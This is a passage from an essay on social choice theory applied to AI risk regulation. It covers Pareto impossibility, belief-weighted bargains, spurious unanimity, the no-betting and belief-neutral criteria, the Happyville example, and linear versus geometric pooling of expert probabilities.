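Another way to keep the Pareto principle is to give up the single social belief. Dana scores deployment using her own probability and values, Emil scores it using his, and society adds the two scores. The total is −1.105, so society rejects deployment. This method can never overrule a unanimous preference, because if each person scores one policy higher, its total is higher too.

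The drawback is that society no longer has a probability of its own. Catastrophe contributes −10 to the total from Dana and −0.6 from Emil. Their sum, −10.6, could represent a 10% chance of something valued at −106 or a 5% chance of something valued at −212, and no one could tell which from society's choices. An agency using this method therefore could not determine the "probability and magnitude" it is supposed to weigh under the FRONTIER Act.

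Mongin reaches the same result by letting the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world. Economists have good reasons to allow this, and the standard example of such a state is whether the person is alive or dead. With no further restriction, a social ranking that respects everyone always exists, but "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". Mongin also tries an intermediate approach that uses people's hypothetical choices under stated probabilities to help reveal their actual beliefs. The impossibility then returns, but only for sets of states in which people's values differ enough.

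Whether extinction is an exception to the theorem on these grounds depends on how one describes the states. If the state is "humanity is extinct", no policy makes any difference within it, since nothing is worth anything to people who no longer exist. If the state is "this system would cause extinction if deployed", the outcome depends on the government's choice, so the theorem still applies.

### Bargains that shift weight over time

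Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what adding up expected utilities means for a policy that responds to events. The motivating case was two countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together, but the mathematics fits any agent that acts for parties with different beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Critch proved that every such policy follows the same rule as evidence comes in:

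new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that party had given to what happened

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The formula resembles Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, but it weights people's interests, so a party's values count for more if it predicts well.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure it will see green. They can agree in advance that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an equal split. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. No rule with fixed weights could give both of them an expected 27. If they had shared the same beliefs, the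 weights would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

The agreement is a bet in which each expects to gain only because they expect the other to lose. Whatever the colour, one of them ends up with 30 and the other with nothing, whereas an equal split would have given them a total of 40.

A law on AI could contain a similar bet. Suppose a worried party gives a 60% chance, and a sceptical party 15%, that tests will find an agreed warning sign within three years. The parties start with equal weights. The worried party's weight rises to 80% if the sign appears and falls to 32% if it does not. The law might then tighten or loosen its limits on AI development in line with the winner's values.

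### When the disputed event is extinction

Bets of this kind work badly when the disputed event is extinction. Suppose Ana and Chen start with equal weights. If ten years pass safely, Ana's weight falls to about 47%. If the catastrophe happens, her weight rises to about 95%, but there are no decisions left for her to influence.

The worried side would therefore have to receive its benefits in advance. It might ask for strict limits on AI now and offer to accept looser ones later if nothing goes wrong. The formula already favours this arrangement slightly, since Ana has more weight before the ten years are up than afterwards. But a party that expects extinction also expects never to have to keep its promise, so the sceptical side would want some assurance that it would do so.

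Warning signs and smaller disasters are easier to bet on than extinction because people will be alive to settle the bets, but their outcomes may not resolve the disagreement about extinction. In the forecasting study of sceptics and concerned experts, the answer to even one of the best test questions would probably have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. A bargain could therefore transfer a good deal of influence based on test results while barely reducing the disagreement about extinction.

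The losing side may also break the agreement. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties are still willing to honour them once the bets are settled. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, studied the temptation to break such an agreement in a small simulation. A software agent moved across a grid on behalf of two parties who wanted it to reach different goals. One party believed that every move would work as intended, while the other believed that a move would fail 20% of the time.

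In a world where every move worked, the agent first headed for the goal of the party that expected failures. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned towards the other party's goal. The losing party's own estimate of its expected reward then fell sharply, and that is when it would be most tempted to withdraw. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the other party lost all its weight at once because it had given failure a probability of zero. Someone who says a warning sign is impossible would likewise risk losing all their weight if the sign appeared.

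A government would find it especially hard to keep such a bargain over decades, since a later legislature can repeal it. Critch also notes that the theorem assumes the parties know one another's beliefs and have finished learning from them, and that people might misstate their beliefs to get better terms. A Pareto optimal bargain can also be unfair, since it can serve one party and ignore the other.

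### Ranges instead of single probabilities

All these results assume that each person has one exact probability for every event. Many people would rather give a range for the risk, such as 1% to 10%, and economists call this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that allowing for ambiguity helps less than one might hope in respecting everyone's preferences.

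In Nakamura's model, each person has a utility function and also gives every possible probability p a score, c(p), for how implausible it seems. The most plausible probabilities score zero. A person ranks policy f at least as high as policy g if, for every p,

expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p

So f may do worse than g under some probability, but only by an amount that depends on how far-fetched the person finds that probability. Society ranks policies in the same way. This is much looser than premises 1 and 2. People and society may be unable to rank some pairs of policies, and their rankings need not be transitive (they may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C).

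The theorem also assumes that each person cares about some pair of outcomes to which everyone else is indifferent, and that utilities have no upper or lower limit. The second assumption is a problem for anyone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome and gives it a finite value. But Nakamura notes that the proof works without it in the simpler case where each person treats a range of probabilities as equally plausible and ignores the rest.

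Under these assumptions, a society that obeys the Pareto principle must give somebody zero weight unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. If one person's best guess is 5% and another's is 6%, society cannot give weight to both, even if both people take everything from 1% to 20% seriously. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that people's ranges must overlap. Nakamura's stricter result is that their best guesses must coincide.

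The theorem does allow a social belief that respects shared preferences when people's ranges of most plausible probabilities overlap. If one person treats everything from 1% to 10% as equally plausible, and another everything from 5% to 20%, society can use the range they share, 5% to 10%. If both people prefer a policy at every probability in their own ranges, they both prefer it at every probability in the shared range, so society does too. But society may then be unable to rank some policies. With the averaged values from the deployment example, deploying looks better at 5% and worse at 10%, so society ranks neither choice above the other, even though the government still has to pick one.

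## When unanimous agreement should not bind society

One way to avoid the impossibility theorem is to narrow the Pareto principle so that some unanimous preferences no longer bind society. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) gives the classic argument for this. Unanimity is *spurious* when people agree on a choice for reasons that contradict one another. The paper dates from 1997, and economists drew on it long before a journal published it.

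Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. An international body will pay for it if the people of the poor country want it, and they all do. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many goods and people that it will end a way of life they think backward. The other group treasures that way of life and wants the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more traffic and convenience. Mongin holds that their agreement gives the international body no reason to build it.

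### Why agreement needs reasons

The argument has three premises:

1. An observer who ranks one policy above another should have reasons for the ranking.
2. People's preferences between policies are not, taken alone, such a reason.
3. The observer may draw reasons only from people's preferences and from the reasons people have for them.

The second and third premises require the observer to rely on people's reasons. If those reasons contradict one another, the observer cannot adopt them all, and the premises give no way to choose among them. So the agreement doesn't require the observer to favour the bridge, though it isn't a reason to oppose it either.

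This problem can arise even when everyone is rational. Mongin assumes reflective people who maximise expected utility and can defend their views, but their reasons for agreeing can still conflict. Such cases are common. If two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Mongin defends it by pointing out that a taste for reading is not a claim on public money for libraries, even if everybody shares it. A preference can also conflict with a person's welfare, as when a smoker prefers to keep smoking although stopping would be better overall. Someone who thinks people are entitled to run their own affairs may reply that a wish shared by everyone is a reason in itself. Mongin treats that as a separate principle, democratic sovereignty,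 under which a unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate whatever the voters' reasons. If every citizen voted to lift all limits on AI, a government might have to comply, but the vote would not prove that lifting them was the better policy.

The third premise requires the observer to be passive. A government with its own evidence about AI risk could side with one group, but it would then be relying on that evidence rather than on the agreement.

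### A duel and a race

In 2004 Gilboa and colleagues made a similar point with a duel. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight, and either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more. Their forecasts cannot both be right, yet because both men prefer to fight, the Pareto principle requires society to prefer the duel.

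A race to build advanced AI could have the same structure. Suppose Gwen and Hugo run rival laboratories, or lead rival states, and could agree on a limit that would keep them level. Each values winning a race at 1, the limit at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 90% sure of winning. Each therefore expects racing to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so both turn down the limit. But whoever wins, their combined result is 1 − 5 = −4. If they agreed on the odds, whatever the odds were, at least one of them would want the limit.

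The example leaves out the public and any danger that the race itself causes a catastrophe, and both omissions make the race look better. Even so, Gilboa and colleagues would not conclude from such a case that society should forbid the race. They claim only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel.

### Counting agreement only on agreed odds

Gilboa and colleagues fix the Pareto principle by restricting it to policies where everyone agrees on the probability of each possible outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such policies, society must be indifferent too. The restricted principle applies to a bet on a fair coin but not to the race, because people disagree about how likely the race's outcomes are.

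They proved that a society meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of individual utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to one. The result about probabilities is surprising, because the condition covers only events whose probabilities people agree on, yet it determines how society must treat the events they dispute.

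A coin helps to show why. Suppose Gwen gives two events, A and B, a probability of 90% each, and Hugo gives them 10% each. Now consider the combined event "heads and A, or tails and not B", where the coin is fair and independent of both events. Gwen's probability for it is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1, or 50%. Hugo's is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9, also 50%. Both are therefore indifferent between winning a prize if the combined event happens and winning it if it does not. Since they agree, the condition applies, so society must also be indifferent and give the combined event 50%. It can do so only if it considers A and B equally likely. Society's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the probabilities that individuals give it.

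Now use the coin to choose between any two events, C and D. Each person's probability for "heads and C, or tails and D" lies halfway between their probabilities for C and for D, and so does society's. A rule that always takes halfway points to halfway points is a straight-line rule, which makes society's probability a weighted sum. The weights add up to one because everybody, including society, gives 100% to a certain event. (The formal proof needs no coin. It assumes that people can divide any event into parts as improbable as they like.)

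The result is *linear pooling*, in which the group's probability is a weighted arithmetic average of its members' probabilities. The theorem does not fix the weights, and further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights or a single person with all the weight. In the race, these weights hardly matter. If society weights the two leaders' interests equally, racing is worth −2 on average whoever wins, so society prefers the limit whatever it believes about who will win. It would prefer the race only if it weighted one leader's interests more than eleven times as heavily as the other's.

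A society that averages beliefs and values will still deploy the AI system that Dana and Emil both oppose, and a drawback of the restricted principle is that it allows this.

### Looking for one belief that everyone could share

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, reject fewer unanimous agreements. Under their test, society should accept a change if everyone it affects prefers it and they would all still prefer it under some common probability, which need not be anyone's actual belief.

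They contrast two deals. In the first, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two-thirds and Bill at one-third, and no shared probability would make both want the bet. In the second, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million or lose the $1 million invested in it. She puts the chance of success at 90% but will not risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30% but is willing to invest the million for half the profit. Both would want this deal under either probability, so its appeal does not depend on their disagreement.

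The race fails the test because no single belief would make both leaders prefer it. Gwen would need her chance of winning to be above five in six, and Hugo would need it to be below one in six. An outsider can check this from the payoffs, without knowing what either leader believes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler imagine a financial regulator asking the parties to a large trade to produce one belief under which they all gain. An AI regulator could ask Gwen and Hugo for such a belief, and they would be unable to produce one. Failing the test removes an argument for the race but is not an argument against it. The test doesn't favour the limit either, because neither leader prefers the limit.

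Dana and Emil's refusal passes the no-betting test because both would still refuse at Dana's probability of 10%. Their agreement therefore counts, although a society that averages would overrule it. *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar case. A country's fishing industry and its environmental technology firms both want an expensive system that would protect fish stocks if the sea warmed by at least three degrees. The fishers expect four degrees of warming, while the technology firms expect two but want the contract. Danan and colleagues call this agreement spurious because the fishers would withdraw their support if they accepted the firms' forecast. Under the no-betting test, the agreement counts because both groups would want the system if they accepted the fishers' forecast. A law on AI testing could attract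 similar support from worried citizens and from companies that sell the tests but think the danger is small.

Someone can make almost any agreed gamble pass the test by adding a wonderful outcome to the list of possibilities, a weakness that matters for speculative technology. Suppose that a race could also end in such abundance that both leaders gain 10, though each considers this impossible. If the two are otherwise equally likely to win, any shared probability of abundance above one in six makes the race attractive to both, so the race now passes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge the general problem. They allow beliefs that nobody holds because, once people disagree, at least one of them is wrong and perhaps all of them are.

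They also had voluntary trades in mind. For choices a country must make as a whole, such as whether to use nuclear power, they refer back to the averaging in the 2004 paper. Whether to cap AI capabilities is also a choice a country must make as a whole.

### Testing a policy against every belief in the range

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, are willing to rank a bet below no bet. They start from a wager between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, over a pillow's filling. Joe was 90% sure it was natural, and Bob was 90% sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would spend $50 on a new one. Each expected to gain $35, even though together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

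Under the *belief-neutral criterion*, a planner evaluates both options using each person's probabilities and then every weighted average of them. One option is better if it does at least as well under all of these probabilities and better under some, so the planner doesn't have to decide who is right. By this test, not betting is better than betting, and the limit is better than the race, at least for a planner who gives the two people's interests equal weight.

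The criterion is far less useful when people disagree about whether a policy does any good. In another version of the story, Bob thinks the pillow is poisonous and that removing it would be worth $100 to society. The bet then produces a net gain on Bob's beliefs and a net loss on Joe's, so the criterion cannot rank it. Most disputes over AI risk look like this. In the running example, the rule is worth having for Ana and Chen only if the risk is above about 2.2%, and Ana puts the risk at 10% while Chen puts it at 0.5%.

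For such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner to "avoid any market intervention". That may be a sensible default for financial markets, but for AI it would let the least worried citizen decide, because one person who assigns a low enough probability to harm could prevent the criterion from ever supporting a rule.

### Letting society keep a range

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) lets individuals and society each hold a set of probabilities. In its example, the French government thinks the chance of four degrees of global warming under some European policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. If the European Commission is to respect every preference that both governments hold at all the probabilities in their own ranges, it may use only the overlap, from 40% to 50%.

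That approach fails if the ranges don't overlap, so Danan and colleagues also offer a weaker principle. The *common-taste* principle counts agreement only when everyone values the possible outcomes in the same way. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities must lie between the lowest and highest that anyone finds plausible, here 10% and 60%. Society can use the whole span, part of it, or a single number within it. Using the whole span amounts to the belief-neutral criterion when each person has a single probability.

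If society keeps a range of probabilities, more than one policy may remain after the comparison. Danan and colleagues prove that almost any consistent way of choosing among them puts some weight on a policy's worst expected result within the range and the rest on its best. A more cautious society puts more weight on the worst. Suppose that a government takes everything between Chen's 0.5% and Ana's 10% as plausible. The expected loss is then between 0.45 and 9.05 units without the rule, and 2 units with it. A government that always puts the same weight on the worst case will adopt the rule if that weight is above about 18%. Once people accept the range, they still have to agree on how cautious to be, but not on whose probability is right.

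The table compares these approaches on the race and on Dana and Emil's decision. People's interests get equal weight in every row, and their beliefs also get equal weight in the averaging row.

| Approach | Race or agreed limit | Deploy the system or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Pareto principle | Race | Refuse |
| Averaging (restricted Pareto) | Limit | Deploy |
| No-betting test | No ranking | Refuse |
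| Belief-neutral criterion | Limit | No ranking |
| Common-taste principle | Limit | Depends on the beliefs society keeps |

### Whether this is paternalism

Overriding a preference that everyone shares looks paternalistic, and Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that description. They reply that the criterion does not judge people's private decisions. It would not stop an investor from putting most of her savings into one company, for example, because nobody else's beliefs are involved. Their main concern is harm to others, which they measure using the beliefs of the person who causes it. By Gwen's forecast, she gains 0.4 from the race and Hugo loses 4.4. By Hugo's forecast, he gains 0.4 and Gwen loses 4.4. A government that blocks the race can therefore cite what each leader already believes about the other's prospects, without claiming to forecast better than they do.

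This reply does not apply to Dana and Emil. By Dana's estimate, refusing is better for both of them. A government that deploys the system anyway has to argue that her 10% estimate is too high, and it needs evidence for that.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. This assumption is plausible when two rivals are each 90% sure of beating the other. Distortion is harder to show in estimates of the probability of catastrophe, since the sceptics and concerned experts in the forecasting study differed mainly in their starting assumptions.

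### Averages and new evidence

When an agency takes the arithmetic average of people's probabilities, the result can depend on whether it averages before or after applying Bayes' rule to new evidence. Suppose Ana and Chen see a warning sign that both consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Ana's probability rises from 10% to about 53%, and Chen's from 0.5% to about 5%, so the average of their new probabilities is about 29%. If the agency instead averages their original probabilities, it gets 5.25%, which the same evidence raises to about 36%.

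An agency can avoid the clash by shifting weight towards whoever gave the evidence the higher probability, as in the bargains that Critch studied. Ana's weight would rise from 50% to about 65%, and the average of the new probabilities would also be 36%. The agency can instead use geometric averages, which are compatible with Bayes' rule. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, report that Franz Dietrich obtained a theorem like that of Gilboa and colleagues for these averages. With equal weights, the geometric average of Ana's and Chen's beliefs is about 2.3%, less than half the arithmetic average, and the rule in the running example then only just passes.

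### Agreement that hides information

People can also agree on a probability and all be wrong in a way that an outsider could detect. In Mongin's example, an urn holds mostly black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. For someone who drew a white ball, the total is even only if the other person also drew white, so they answer 10%. If both people answer 10%, every average of their answers is also 10%. But the observer can infer from their answers that both drew white, so the total is two and the true probability is 100%.

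Something similar could happen in a safety review of a system that causes a disaster only if both of its safeguards fail. Suppose one team discovers that the first safeguard does not work, another discovers the same about the second, and each assumes a 10% chance that the safeguard it did not test is faulty. Both teams will report a 10% risk of disaster. A regulator who relies on this agreement will miss that neither safeguard works.

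Pivato and Tchouante call the problem "complementary ignorance". It affects the restricted Pareto principle because the people agree on the probabilities. They add that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the principle would also know enough to pool their information. The remedy is to have people share their evidence before anyone averages their conclusions. Mongin's two people would correct themselves as soon as they heard each other's answers. Hidden evidence probably explains little of the gap between sceptics and concerned experts, because long discussion barely narrowed it. Hidden evidence may matter more between companies and their regulators, because companies can keep test results to themselves.

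Pivato and Tchouante's broader objection is that the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues addresses both whose welfare counts and what to believe. The first is an ethical question and the second is a question about evidence, so they see no reason for one theorem to settle both. They separate the two by applying the Pareto principle to events on which even people with very different beliefs nearly agree. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will still give each digit about a 10% chance of appearing in some distant decimal place. Agreement on policies that depend on such events is enough to make society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, without restricting what society believes.

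### A planner who distrusts every model

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) poses a different challenge to averaging. It opens with experts who disagree about whether AI will bring medical advances or human extinction. The planner in the paper fears that everyone's model of the world is somewhat wrong. To judge a policy, the planner imagines an adversary who picks the true probabilities to make the policy turn out badly, but who incurs a penalty for straying from the models the planner finds plausible. The planner chooses those models from the range spanned by people's beliefs to make the best achievable welfare as high as possible.

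Such a planner always adopts one person's belief. Keeping fewer models restricts the adversary more, so the planner keeps only one. It never blends two people's models, because it regards a mixture as a statistical artefact with less support than either model.

The result depends heavily on how the planner selects models. Under Ana's 10%, the best policy is the rule, with a loss of 2 units. Under Chen's 0.5%, the best policy is to do nothing, with an expected loss of 0.45. If we ignore the adversary, a planner who picks the belief that makes the best policy look best will pick Chen's, which is an odd choice for someone worried about being wrong. Under stricter conditions, the planner can also end up averaging beliefs again. If people's tastes differ enough and each person accepts a range of models around a favourite, the ranges may have only one model in common. That model is a weighted average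 of the favourites, and the planner has to use it.

### When everyone withholds judgment

Someone who assigns a range of probabilities to an outcome often cannot say which of two policies is better. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, ask whether society should respect that hesitation. Under their principle, if nobody judges one policy to be at least as good as another, society should not either.

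This condition leads to a worse impossibility than the Pareto principle does, although it sounds even more modest. Suppose two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In state A the reform gives the first politician 30 and the second −70, and in state B the payoffs are reversed. Both think the chance of state A is between 20% and 80%. At 80% the first politician expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at 20% the second does, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. Yet the average of their payoffs from the reform is −20 in both states, so a society that weights them equally must prefer the status quo, even though neither politician does.

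The two politicians hold the same range of probabilities, but their shared hesitation is still spurious because each is thinking of a different end of that range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when people's tastes are diverse enough, a society that respects every such hesitation must ignore someone's tastes, unless everyone holds the same single probability.

Kurata and Nakamura then apply the principle only where people value the outcomes in the same way, which removes the impossibility. The restricted principle still limits how much disagreement society may discard. For every combination of one plausible probability from each person, society must keep at least one weighted average of them. Suppose one adviser's range for the catastrophe probability is 1% to 10% and another's is 5% to 20%. The common-taste principle of Danan and colleagues would let a government settle on 1% alone or 20%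 alone. Under Kurata and Nakamura's condition, the government's official range must include everything from 5% to 10%, the probabilities that both advisers find plausible.

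## Whose probability should count

A government that stops treating every shared preference as binding can use a single official probability, but it has to decide where that number comes from. In the running example, a government that discounts at 1% would adopt the rule if it used Ana's probability of 10% and reject it if it used Chen's 0.5%.

### Four possible sources

The government could use the *ex ante* approach, which judges a policy by each citizen's own beliefs about how it will affect them. The best argument for this approach is that the citizens are the ones at risk. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) describes a similar appeal to fairness in debates over whose ethics to build into AI, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. If a citizen thinks a policy has a 10% chance of killing her family, she has a complaint against a government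 that imposes it because somebody else put the chance at 0.5%.

The argument for using experts' probabilities is based on outcomes. Under the *ex post* approach, a government applies one probability to everyone and judges a policy by how well people would actually fare. A disaster does as much harm to people who thought it unlikely as to people who expected it, so the government should use the most accurate estimate it can find.

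If nobody can tell which experts are accurate, a weighted pool of their probabilities is attractive because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Baum points out that such "wise crowd" arguments need an independent standard for judging which answers are better, and that this is hard to find in ethics. Probabilities can be judged against what happens, although nobody could do this after human extinction.

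An official body could publish one probability estimate, defend it in public and use it for every decision, so that two agencies don't regulate the same model on contradictory assumptions. It could also see confidential test results. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a similar proposal for a treaty under which countries would pause AI development once their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable.

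The official body would still need to draw on somebody's beliefs. According to Baum, the designers of any such process must decide in advance whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. The process can't make these choices itself, because someone has to choose the experts before they can decide anything.

### Happyville

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, imagined a town whose residents disagree with experts about a risk. Happyville has 1,000 adults and an above-average cancer rate, and all the adults think a natural contaminant in the drinking water may be the cause. Each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The ten best risk assessors in the world find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust officials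 and are still frightened. Portney asked readers whether the yearly benefit of treating the water was $1 million, zero or something in between.

*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two ways a director could respond when residents fear their water is unsafe but the director believes it is safe. A "populist" director maximises welfare calculated from the residents' beliefs, and would clean the water. A "paternalist" uses the director's own beliefs, but may clean the water too, because residents change their behaviour in response to regulation. Suppose each resident spends $600 a year on bottled water and would stop if the town treated the supply, at a cost of $400 each. Treatment then saves each resident $200, even though the water was already safe.

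Fear is also a harm in itself. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, shows that people's well-being depends on the risks they perceive as well as the risks they run. A regulator who follows the evidence therefore still needs to know what the public believes, because those beliefs affect how people feel and behave. If many people lie awake worrying about AI, or refuse a useful medical tool out of fear, a rule that reassures them has some value even if the danger is tiny. But that value is limited to the fear and avoidance the rule prevents, so it does not grow with the size of the imagined disaster, as it would if the regulator multiplied the public's probability by the value of humanity's future.

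There may also be cheaper ways to reassure people. *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World* similarly argues that passengers' exaggerated fear of air travel gives no reason for stricter airline safety standards. Kuran and Sunstein (2007), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, give another reason for caution about public beliefs. The more people talk about a danger, the more plausible it seems, which makes them talk about it more. A regulator who responds with a strict rule may reinforce this cycle, since the rule looks like official confirmation of the danger.

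Portney also asked what would change if the contaminant came from a factory and the town sued. A reader who had put the benefit at $1 million then had to decide whether the factory should pay that much each year in damages for a substance the best assessors think harmless. The residents' willingness to pay is a stronger argument when they are spending their own money. A limit on AI development is more like the lawsuit, because much of the burden falls on developers and on patients waiting for new medicines, and these groups may not share the fear behind it.

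In the reverse case, the ten assessors agree that the water will kill one resident in a hundred over the next decade, but the residents think it is pure and would pay nothing to treat it. The populist director leaves the water alone, and about ten people die. That is much harder to defend than building an unnecessary treatment plant, though the director has followed the same principle in both towns. The residents also take no precautions of their own, which leaves more for the director to do. According to *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, in many situations the effect of disagreement on the regulator's best policy depends on how far apart the two sides' beliefs are, regardless of which side is more worried.

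AI policy could resemble either town, since Americans report a great deal of worry about AI in polls but give lower probabilities than experts when asked about a specific disaster. More importantly, it differs from both towns because nobody can test for human extinction the way Happyville's assessors tested the water. Those assessors all agree, while the people who have studied extinction risk most give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

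### Who is an expert on extinction

People trust weather forecasters because anyone can compare thousands of their forecasts with the weather. The way those forecasts are scored has to reward honesty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, gives the example of a forecaster who thinks tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If her pay equals the probability she gave to whatever happens, she expects to earn 0.54 by reporting those probabilities and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun. Under a *proper scoring rule*, such as a penalty equal to the squared error, she expects to do best by reporting what she believes.

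No scoring rule can reliably identify the better forecaster of disasters that hardly ever happen. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a probability of 0.1%, another gives each 0.5%, and none of them happens. That outcome is only about 1.5 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's. Records on short-run questions about AI build up faster, but someone who predicts next year's models well may still be bad at predicting how a society would respond to much more capable ones.

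Economists have devised ways to reward forecasts that nobody can check. In Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", each expert gives a forecast and predicts the other experts' forecasts. The method rewards experts for predicting the others accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more popular than the group expected. If everyone else answers truthfully, an expert does best by answering truthfully too. An agency could use this method to discourage its advisers from shading their estimates, but honest estimates can still be wrong.

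Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know the most advanced systems best usually work for the companies that build them. Their financial interest mostly favours low estimates, which help to avoid regulation. It can also favour high estimates, if talk of danger makes a product sound powerful or leads to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Estimates that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In Happyville, some of the assessors who cleared the water worked for an activist group called Campaign Against Environmental Cancer, which makes their finding more convincing. A developer's employee who warns of a high risk is more convincing for the same reason, though less so after resigning to campaign on the issue.

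Self-selection can distort an expert average even if everyone reasons well. Imagine 1,000 people who look briefly into AI risk. Of these, 900 put the catastrophe probability at 1% and 100 put it at 20%, for an average of 2.9%. All of the worried people then specialise in the subject, but only 30 of the others do. The average among specialists is 15.6%, although nobody has learned anything. Selection works in the opposite direction at AI companies, because people who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to join.

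This doesn't show that specialists are wrong. Cancer researchers also tend to think their subject is important, and that doesn't make them wrong about it. One check is to pay people with no prior commitment to study the evidence and see whether their estimates change. The forecasting study of sceptics and concerned experts came close to this, because its superforecasters had not chosen AI risk as a career. They hardly changed their estimates, but the study can't show which side weighed the arguments correctly.

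An agency can divide the question among several groups, so that nobody has to be an expert on extinction as a whole. AI researchers know most about how quickly capabilities are growing, security specialists about whether safeguards would hold, and scholars of past disasters about how governments respond. Somebody still has to combine their answers into an overall estimate.

### Two ways to pool

The simplest way to combine estimates is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average:

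p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The weights, w, add up to one. The main alternative averages *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so that 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the odds together after raising each to the power of its weight:

p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂/(1 − p₂)]^w₂ × …

With two people and equal weights, this is the square root of the product of their odds.

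The arithmetic average of the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is 10.1%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.25 and about 0.0012, is about 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. At a discount rate of 1%, the rule in the running example has an expected benefit of 9.1 units under the arithmetic average and 1.5 under the geometric mean. The rule costs 2 units, so a government that trusted both groups equally would adopt it if it used the arithmetic average and reject it if it used the geometric mean.

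*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the case for the geometric mean with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives that bed a probability of 0.04%, splitting the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same after looking under the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 50%. The geometric mean, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one, gives it about 95%, because a near-zero probability from either expert sharply lowers the combined probability for a bed. The thesis also reports that the geometric mean typically does better than the arithmetic mean on real forecasts.

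Whether a low estimate deserves respect depends on where it came from. The sceptics' estimates in the forecasting study came largely from their starting assumptions rather than from direct evidence that the risk was low. The comparison of methods also used real forecasts on questions with known answers, so it provides little evidence about how the methods perform on events that may never happen.

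The argument for the arithmetic average assumes instead that one expert has the right model of the world and the others don't. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of one expert at 10%, another at 1%, and no way to know which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the laws of probability give half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean is about 3.2%, which would be too low. For the forecasting study's two groups, a 50% chance that the sceptics are exactly right still leaves an overall risk of at least 10%, because the other 50% carries a risk of 20%.

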